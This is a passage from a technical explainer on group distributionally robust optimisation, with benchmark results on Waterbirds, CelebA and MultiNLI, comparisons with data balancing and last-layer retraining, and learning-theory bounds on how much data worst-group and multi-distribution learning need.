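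Hashimoto and colleagues were particularly concerned about groups that shrink over time. If a service works badly for some users, they leave, and the next version has even less data from people like them. To study this, the researchers trained text-completion models on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. They asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of a model, then used their answers to simulate how the groups of users would change. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. The workers copied assigned tweets, so the results may differ for people writing in their own dialect.

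Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typewritten ones, without marking which were which. When 10% were typewritten, DRO reduced the error rate on new typewritten digits from 2.1% to 0.6%. When 1% were typewritten, the rate fell only from 6.0% to 5.2%, and when none were, it fell from 17.4% to 16.8%. The error rate on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. In this test, robust training helped most when the training data contained a fair number of typewritten digits.

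Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. The high-loss cases it protects may not be the people who have suffered discrimination.

### Birds, hair colour and sentence pairs

The best-known tests of group DRO use data in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three data sets:

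- Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model must decide whether the person's hair is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.
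- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word in a second sentence that follows from the first.

Each combination of right answer and clue forms a group. The table gives the accuracy on test data. The last two columns show results for models trained with regularisation, meaning techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One technique is a penalty on large parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, and the other is stopping training early.

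| Test accuracy | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO, strong penalty | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.0% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, average | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CelebA, worst group | 41.1% | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.5% | 82.0% | – | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 65.7% | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

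Without strong regularisation, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Large neural networks can memorise their training data, and these models had at least 99% training accuracy in every group. When the loss is close to zero on every training case, the average loss and the largest group loss are both nearly as low as they can be. Changing the group weights then has little effect, because there is hardly any loss left to multiply. Group DRO did make a difference on Waterbirds, which is possible because many different models fit the training data perfectly and the two methods can arrive at different ones.

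Regularisation forces the model to make some errors in training, and the objective then determines which groups they affect. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, training accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% with ERM, compared with 97.5% with group DRO. The penalty also lowered ERM's test accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 21.3%.

Accuracy also drops more between training and testing for small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss during training, where n_g is the number of training cases in the group and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 cases and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,500. The adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while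 average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

They also tried a simpler way to help the worst group, which was to sample every group equally often. After similar tuning, this method's accuracy in the worst group was only a few points below group DRO's on the two image data sets. On MultiNLI, it lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2% and accuracy in the worst group from 66.4% to 64.8%.

A model can have a low training loss in every group and still fail often on new cases from one of them. Without strong regularisation, the CelebA model trained with group DRO classified all 1,387 training pictures of blond men correctly, but its worst-group failure rate on new pictures was 58.9%. Calculating a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate from those training pictures would give 0.2%, but the bound doesn't apply to cases used in training.

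Test results for the worst group can also be imprecise. In the comparison with equal sampling, group DRO's best accuracy for the worst group in CelebA was 88.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That standard deviation implies that the group had fewer than 200 test pictures. The group's observed failure rate was 11.1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 16%.

### Simple balancing and better tuning

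Much of the advantage of group DRO disappeared when other researchers tuned the simpler methods more carefully. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and trained a model five times with each combination. They added a fourth data set, CivilComments, in which a model must recognise toxic comments, some of which mention groups such as women or Muslims. One of their methods discards training cases at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 of the original 4,795.

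| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Groups cut to equal size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO is clearly better only on MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, worst-group accuracy averages 82.2% with equal-sized groups and 81.3% with group DRO, and training on the reduced data with equal-sized groups was about seven times as fast. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is different because negation words help with only a small proportion of its sentence pairs.

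Discarding data works because it removes the misleading clue. A land background almost always means a landbird in the full training data, but half of the birds on land in the balanced data are waterbirds, so the model has to use the bird's own features instead of the background. Adding more pictures of landbirds on land would strengthen the clue. Giving more weight to rare cases has the same effect as discarding data at first, but a large network can eventually memorise the rare cases, so developers must stop training at the right moment. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing reduces the worst group's error for a simple type of classifier when the data contain enough extreme values.

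ERM did much better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in the earlier ones by Sagawa and colleagues. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the 47.8% and 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported after their own tuning. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, which requires group labels for that set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Developers with only a few group labels should therefore use them for validation first.

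This also affects methods described as working without group labels. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, then trains a second model with extra copies of the cases the first got wrong. Its accuracy on the worst groups averaged 74.1%, hardly better than the 73.5% from well-tuned ERM, and it still relied on group labels to choose its settings.

Another approach retrains only the last layer of a trained network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argue that a network trained with ERM already learns to recognise the bird as well as the background, and that the problem is how the last layer combines the two. They retrain that layer on a small set of cases with equal numbers from each group. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le,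 Schlötterer and Seifert examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but can still leave the model relying on misleading clues.

Results from a later comparison are also mixed. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report that last-layer retraining nearly matched group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (90.2% compared with 90.6%) and had a higher average accuracy (97.0% compared with 92.7%). On CelebA, however, last-layer retraining had a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO.

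### When the group itself changes

The minimax guarantee covers any change in the groups' shares, but it assumes that the cases within each group stay the same. Jo and colleagues broke this assumption by training models on CelebA pictures in which none of the blond men wore glasses, then testing them on pictures in which all of the blond men did. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. Its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men are about 1% of the data.

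Their own method adds a second kind of worst case to group DRO. Before each update, it moves the network's internal representation of a training case slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, so it is larger for small groups, whose training cases are less likely to be representative. On the shifted pictures, this method was 72.1% accurate on the worst group, which is 12 points better than group DRO but 18 points below its own result on the original data.

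The effect was smaller on Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues trained on data in which waterfowl were the only waterbirds on land, and tested on seabirds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, slightly higher than the 90.6% on the original data, because the original data set mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, the accuracy on the original data was 94.1%, so the shift did make the task harder.

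Few real groups change as completely as one that goes from no glasses to glasses on everyone. But a group with 56 training cases may well lack some kinds of case that are common in use. Developers who suspect that a particular kind is missing, such as people with glasses, can collect cases of that kind for training or test them as a separate group.

### Use in training language models

Researchers have begun to apply group DRO to language models. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses it to reduce demographic bias and groups sentences by what they mention. For example, sentences with gendered language form one group and sentences with religious terms form another. These are groups of text, so a lower loss on sentences about religion doesn't show that the model works equally well for religious users.

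In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this method to teach models to solve mathematical problems. During training, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Standard methods sample all problems equally often and allow the same number of attempts for each, so much of the training is spent on problems that the model can already solve. Panaganti and colleagues group problems by how often the model has recently solved them. They then give more weight to groups with a high average loss or, in a separate version, move attempts from easy problems to harder ones without increasing the total number of attempts.

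They tested this on three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. Compared with standard training, reweighting the groups raised this share by 10.6% on average, and reallocating the attempts raised it by 10.1%. These are relative gains, so if a model solved 50% of the problems after standard training, it would solve about 55% with either method.

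The gains are in overall accuracy, not in the accuracy of the worst group. A worst-group rate would also mean little, because the groups depend on the model's own results. A problem leaves the hardest group as soon as the model learns to solve it, so that group always has a low success rate, however good the model becomes. The noise objection also applies, because if the answer key is wrong for some problems, the model will keep failing on them, and they will stay in the hardest group and keep receiving extra weight. To find out whether the training helps a particular group, such as problems written in Swahili, researchers would have to define the group independently of the model's answers and test the model on new problems from that group.

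## How much data learning for the worst group takes

Training for the worst group often fails because that group has too few training cases. Multi-distribution learning, a branch of learning theory, studies how many cases a developer needs when a model must serve several groups. It treats each group as a separate population, and the goal is a model that does nearly as well as possible on the worst of them. Serving 50 groups can take little more data than serving one, but only if the developer can draw new cases from any group during training.

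### What each extra group costs

Write p_g(h) for the failure rate of a classifier h in group g. The developer picks a class of classifiers, H, and wants a model f that satisfies

max over g of p_g(f) ≤ min over h in H of max over g of p_g(h) + ε.

The tolerance ε limits how much worse the model can be than the best classifier in the class, but it doesn't limit the failure rate itself. If the best classifier fails on 12% of the worst group's cases, a model that meets the goal with ε = 1% can fail on up to 13%.

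The amount of data needed depends on d, the VC dimension, which here measures the richness of the class of classifiers rather than of a class of groups. A linear classifier with 9,999 inputs and a constant term has a VC dimension of 10,000. With a single population and no assumptions about the labels, learning takes about d/ε² cases, which is 100 million for d = 10,000 and ε = 1%.

Learning a separate model for each of k groups takes about kd/ε² cases, or 5 billion for 50 groups. The best method known takes only about (d + k)/ε², or 100.5 million. That is 500,000 cases, or 0.5%, more than learning a model for one population takes.

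All these figures leave out constants and logarithms. They are useful for comparing methods but not for planning how much data to collect.

### Sampling where the model does badly

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues introduced the problem in 2017, under the name "collaborative PAC learning". They assumed that some classifier in the class makes no errors in any group. A single population then needs only about d/ε cases, and they proved that k groups need about (d + k)/ε. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, use the same iterative approach:

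1. Train a model on an equal mixture of all the remaining groups.
2. Test it on fresh cases from each of these groups and set aside the groups where it does well.
3. Repeat with the groups that are left.

If the model's average error over the groups in the mixture is at most ε/2, at most half of those groups can have an error of ε or more. At least half of the remaining groups therefore pass in each round, so 50 groups take at most six rounds. The developer needs enough data to learn six times instead of 50, plus data for the tests. Each group gets the model from the round in which it passed.

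When no classifier is perfect, the developer can't tell whether a high failure rate in a group is a fault of the model or the best that any model could do. Later methods therefore keep every group in training. They give each group a weight, draw training cases from the groups in proportion to those weights, and raise the weights of the groups where the current model does badly. Group DRO changes its weights in the same way, but doesn't use them to choose which groups the next training cases come from.

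Suppose that 50 languages start with a weight of 2% each, and that a model fails on 30% of Swahili cases and 10% of cases in every other language. If the algorithm multiplies each weight by the exponential of the failure rate, Swahili's weight rises to 2.4% after one round. If the gap in failure rates persists for ten rounds, Swahili's weight rises to 13%, and the next 10,000 training cases will include about 1,300 in Swahili instead of 200.

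The guarantee follows from two facts. First, write OPT for the lowest worst-group failure rate in the class. The classifier that achieves it has a failure rate of at most OPT on every mixture of the groups, so a model trained well on the current mixture fails on at most OPT + ε of it. Second, Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, gives the standard guarantee for such weights. Over T rounds, the average failure rate in any one group exceeds the average on the mixtures by at most 2√(ln k/T). If the developer keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each new case, the failure rate in every group is therefore at most

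OPT + ε + 2√(ln k/T).

With 50 groups, bringing the last term down to 1% takes about 156,000 rounds. If every round needs a fresh training set, training takes about (d + k)/ε⁴ cases in total. In the example, that is 200 times as many as learning each group separately would take.

### From an open problem to a settled rate

In 2022, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao greatly reduced the number of cases needed in each round. They described the process as a game between a learner, who chooses models, and an adversary, who chooses groups, and each player needs only one new case per round. For a finite list of N classifiers, this takes about (ln N + k)/ε² cases. A class with VC dimension d is usually infinite, so they first drew about d/ε cases from every group to build a finite list of representatives, which added about dk/ε cases to the total.

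Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) asked in *Open Problem* whether anyone could remove the extra term. Their alternative avoids multiplying d by k but needs d/ε⁴ + k/ε² cases. Two independent groups soon answered the question. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) reuse cases from earlier rounds and need (d + k)/ε² cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound that Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao had already proved.

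Peng reaches nearly the same rate by a different method. The number of rounds depends on how widely a model's failure rates can vary between groups. Peng's algorithm first finds a rough solution, which narrows this range from 1 to about 2√ε. For ε = 1%, the range is 0.2, and the number of rounds falls by a factor of 25. Peng then uses the improved algorithm to find the next rough solution, which narrows the range further. Zhang and colleagues point out that Peng's algorithm takes an exponential amount of computation, whereas theirs only needs a routine that minimises the average error on a data set.

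The table gives the number of cases for d = 10,000 and ε = 1%.

| Method | Formula | 50 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group separately | kd/ε² | 5 billion | 100 billion |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 151 million | 1.1 billion |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 100.5 million | 110 million |

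The logarithms may matter. Awasthi and colleagues suspect that the term with d needs a factor of ln k, which is 3.9 for 50 groups. That would raise the number of cases to 390 million, still far fewer than 5 billion.

### What the low rate requires

The developer must be able to draw a case from any group at any point in training, which is called on-demand sampling. If the developer fixes the number of cases from each group in advance, the number of cases needed in the worst case returns to about dk/ε². Nobody knows beforehand which groups will be hard to learn, so the developer has to collect enough cases from every group to learn it even if it turns out to be hard.

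Drawing cases one at a time is often impractical. A hospital can't recruit a new patient after every update of a model, but it might manage three or four waves of recruitment. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) therefore aims to limit the number of sampling rounds as well as the number of cases.

The low rate also requires a model from outside the original class. The algorithms produce either a random choice among many classifiers or their majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that learning a single fixed classifier from the class can again require about dk/ε² cases. With a random choice, two people with identical records can get different answers, which a bank might find hard to defend to a customer it turned down. The guarantee then applies to the average over these choices.

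Using a separate model for each group is easier in theory but not always allowed. According to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025), people commonly interpret the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out different lending models for different groups.

### Checking can cost more than learning

The rate (d + k)/ε² holds whatever the labels are, while (d + k)/ε holds when a perfect classifier exists. Real data usually fall between these two cases. Hanashiro and colleagues study bounded label noise, where one classifier in the class is the best possible for every group, and each case's label contradicts it with probability at most η, which is below 50%. For example, each label in a set of scans might have at most a 25% chance of being wrong.

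With a single population, this kind of noise does little harm. Learning takes about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) cases, so 25% noise only doubles the number of cases needed. The effect is small because the developer compares classifiers on the same cases. A wrong label counts equally for or against two classifiers that give the same answer, so only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison.

One might expect k groups to need about (d + k)/ε cases, as they do without noise. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that they need about

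d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε).

The additional term comes from checking each group. Training on a mixture produces a model that does well in at least half of the groups, but the developer still has to find out which ones. In a group with a noise rate of 25%, this means distinguishing a failure rate of 25% from one of 26%, which takes about 1/ε² cases. For a general noise rate η, the number is about (η + ε)/ε², the same as for testing a finished model whose failure rate is close to a limit. When a perfect classifier exists, there is no noise and the number falls to about 1/ε.

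For d = 10,000, ε = 1% and 1,000 groups, learning takes d/ε = 1 million cases, while checking takes 10,000 cases per group, or 10 million in total.

| Assumption about the labels | One population | 50 groups | 1,000 groups | 1,000 groups separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect classifier exists | 1 million | 1.005 million | 1.1 million | 1 billion |
| Bounded noise | 1 million | 1.5 million | 11 million | 1 billion |
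| None | 100 million | 100.5 million | 110 million | 100 billion |

Going from one population to 1,000 groups increases the data needed by 10% in the first and last rows, but multiplies it by 11 with bounded noise. Even then, learning all the groups together takes about 1/90 of the data needed to learn them separately.

The factor of ten is k/(dε), so it doubles if the number of groups doubles or ε halves. Constants could change it a lot. For instance, keeping η = 25% in both formulas gives 2.6 million cases for checking and 2 million for learning. The proof that no method can do better applies only when d and 1/ε are both at least 40 million, so the example shows how the number of cases needed scales but isn't a proven minimum.

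Hanashiro and colleagues show that a cleverer algorithm couldn't avoid the checks, by turning any learning algorithm into a testing algorithm. Given a candidate classifier for each group, a developer can test which candidates are close to the best by running the learning algorithm, then comparing each candidate with the learned model on about 1/ε further cases from the group. If learning needed far fewer than 1/ε² cases per group, testing would too.

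They then construct a set of groups that can't be tested with only a few cases. In every group except possibly one, the best classifier always answers 0, and 25% of the labels are 1 because of noise. In the exceptional group, the best classifier answers 1 on a small, randomly chosen set of inputs, which raises the share of 1 labels from 25% to 26%. The developer doesn't know which group might be exceptional, so must draw enough cases from every group to detect a difference of one percentage point.

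Instead of checking a group, the developer can learn it from scratch with about d/ε cases, which is fewer than checking takes when d is below 1/ε. With d = 20 and ε = 1%, learning a group takes 2,000 cases and checking it takes 10,000, so the developer gains nothing by combining the groups.

These results allow a different classifier for each group. Learning a single classifier for everyone takes at least as many cases, since a developer who may use a different classifier for each group could also use that single one in all of them. Whether the same number is enough is an open question.

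The developer needs still more cases to come within ε of the best achievable failure rate in each group, the excess-loss goal that prevents one noisy group from dominating training. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that when noise varies from case to case and the best rates are unknown, the number of cases required includes a further term of k√d/ε. In the example, this term adds another 10 million cases, although the proof again assumes a far larger d.

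### When the data set is fixed

Most developers work with a data set that already exists. Rothblum and Yona formalised this situation in 2021 as multi-group learning, in which one model must do nearly as well in every group as the best classifier for that group. The groups can overlap. Tosh and Hsu gave methods whose excess error in group g, for a list of N classifiers and k groups, is about

√(ln(Nk/δ)/(n π_g)),

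where n is the size of the data set and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. The product n π_g is the expected number of cases from the group, so the smallest group has the weakest guarantee.

With a million training cases, a million candidate classifiers, 100 groups and δ = 5%, the formula gives 1.0 percentage point for a group with 20% of the cases and 14.6 points for a group with 0.1%. Getting 1 point for the smaller group would take about 214,000 cases from that group, or about 214 million cases drawn at random from the whole population.

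For a class with VC dimension d, each group needs about d/ε² of its own cases. With d = 10,000, ε = 1% and 50 equal groups that don't overlap, the data set must contain 5 billion cases, as many as learning each group separately would take. Combining groups no longer reduces the total because the developer can't choose which group the next case comes from.

The number of groups matters much less than their size. With 10,000 groups instead of 100, the guarantee for the smallest group in the example rises only from 14.6 points to 16.1. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues proved in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (October 2026) that this small increase is unavoidable in general.

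The proof uses people with many yes-or-no attributes, each of which defines two groups. The labels depend slightly on one attribute, and the learner doesn't know which. As the number of attributes grows, it becomes more likely that an irrelevant one appears to predict the labels at least as well as the relevant one. Every learner has an error at least proportional to √(ln k), even if it only has to choose between always answering 0 and always answering 1.

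A simpler method is to divide people by their exact combination of groups and train a separate model on each combination. Sun and colleagues show that the error of this method can grow with √k, where k is the number of groups. For 100 groups, √k is 10, while √(ln k) is about 2.1. The division leaves too few cases in each combination, a problem evaluators also face when they test intersections of groups.

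The better method, from Tosh and Hsu, keeps a weight for every pair of a classifier and a group. It goes through the training cases one at a time. When a case comes from a Spanish-speaking minor, the method updates only the pairs for "Spanish" and "under 18", giving more weight to those whose classifiers do well. For a new person, it averages the weights from the whole run, keeps only the pairs for that person's groups, and draws a classifier at random in proportion to their average weights. Each case therefore counts for all the groups it belongs to, and the method never has to learn a rare combination of groups separately.

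Sun and colleagues also show when the error in a group shrinks in proportion to 1/(n π_g) instead of 1/√(n π_g). This happens, for example, if the class contains the best possible classifier for the group and no case in the group is almost equally likely to have either label. Their method achieves the faster rate in groups that meet the condition and the slower rate in the others, and the developer doesn't need to know which groups meet it.

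Learning for the worst group can take a lot of data even when each group has one classifier that is clearly the best on average. Suppose there are three kinds of patient. Kind A always has label 0, kind B always has label 1, and kind C, which makes up half of all patients, has labels close to 50:50. One group contains A and C, and the other contains B and C. Always answering 0 is clearly best in the first group, and always answering 1 in the second. But a single model for both groups must choose an answer for C, and finding the better one takes as much data as detecting a slightly biased coin.

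Developers who can't sample adaptively may still be able to choose in advance how many cases to collect from each group. Fallah and colleagues study this choice for two groups that share one linear model, where the aim is to minimise a weighted average of the groups' errors. For example, a lender may know the characteristics of all its applicants but be able to collect repayment records for only a limited number of borrowers. Such a lender should collect more records from the group that has more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more variable characteristics. This resembles Neyman allocation in testing.

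If the lender doesn't know how the characteristics vary in each group, and those characteristics predict default very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar amounts of data from both. Fallah and colleagues also find that with a small sample, one group's error can rise substantially while the other's falls, even if the weighted average of the two is only slightly worse than intended.

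### When nobody has named the groups

Minimising CVaR over the worst fraction α of cases protects groups even when they aren't labelled, but without labels the developer can't draw extra cases from the worst group. Even measuring the objective for one finished model takes much more data. The table shows how many random cases bring the standard error down to one percentage point for a model that fails on 1% of all cases. The last two rows use the objective of Hashimoto and colleagues, which takes the worst population within a given chi-square radius.

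| Quantity | True value | Random cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 1% | 99 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 10% | 9,900 |
| Worst population, radius 9 | 31% | 25,000 |
| Worst population, radius 81 | 91% | 200,000 |

For pass-or-fail outcomes, CVaR is p/α. When α is 0.1, any error in the estimate of p becomes ten times as large, and offsetting that takes 100 times as many cases. For comparison, measuring a 10% failure rate in a named group to the same precision takes 900 cases from that group.

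In the worst case, the number of cases needed for learning rises from about d/ε² to about d/(αε²), because only a fraction α of the cases affects the objective. With d = 10,000, ε = 1% and α = 10%, it rises from 100 million to 1 billion. The increase is a factor of 10 rather than 100 because d/ε² already allows for overall failure rates as high as 50%.

Some divergences allow the worst population to put even more weight on rare cases. Duchi and Namkoong prove that robustness to such populations can make error fall more slowly as data grows, so that halving the error takes more than four times as much data.

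### How far this applies to large neural networks

The formulas are far too pessimistic to predict how much data a neural network needs. If a network can fit any labels on its n training cases, its VC dimension d is at least n. The upper bound on excess error, about √(d/n), is then 100% or more, so it rules out no error rate. Yet such networks often do well on new cases.

The estimates can be far too high even for small models. Retraining only the last layer of an image network with 2,048 internal features amounts to learning a linear classifier, whose VC dimension d is 2,049. For ε = 5%, d/ε² is about 820,000 cases. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, yet last-layer retraining worked well there even for the worst group. The theory covers the hardest possible data, while a network trained on millions of ordinary photographs already has features that separate most waterbirds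 from landbirds.

The theory is a better guide to how error depends on group size. In the heavily regularised Waterbirds model, the drop in accuracy between training and testing was about 15 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. A drop proportional to 1/√n_g would have been only about eight times as large.

On-demand sampling is also sensible for large networks, although the proofs don't cover them. A developer who can afford 10,000 new labelled cases can buy them in several batches, test the model on every group after each batch, and take the next batch mainly from the groups with the most avoidable errors. The theory gives no reliable estimate of how much this would save.

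The number of cases needed for checking doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the term k/ε² doesn't contain d. Distinguishing a failure rate of 25% from one of 26% takes thousands of fresh cases from each group, whether the model has ten thousand parameters or a trillion.
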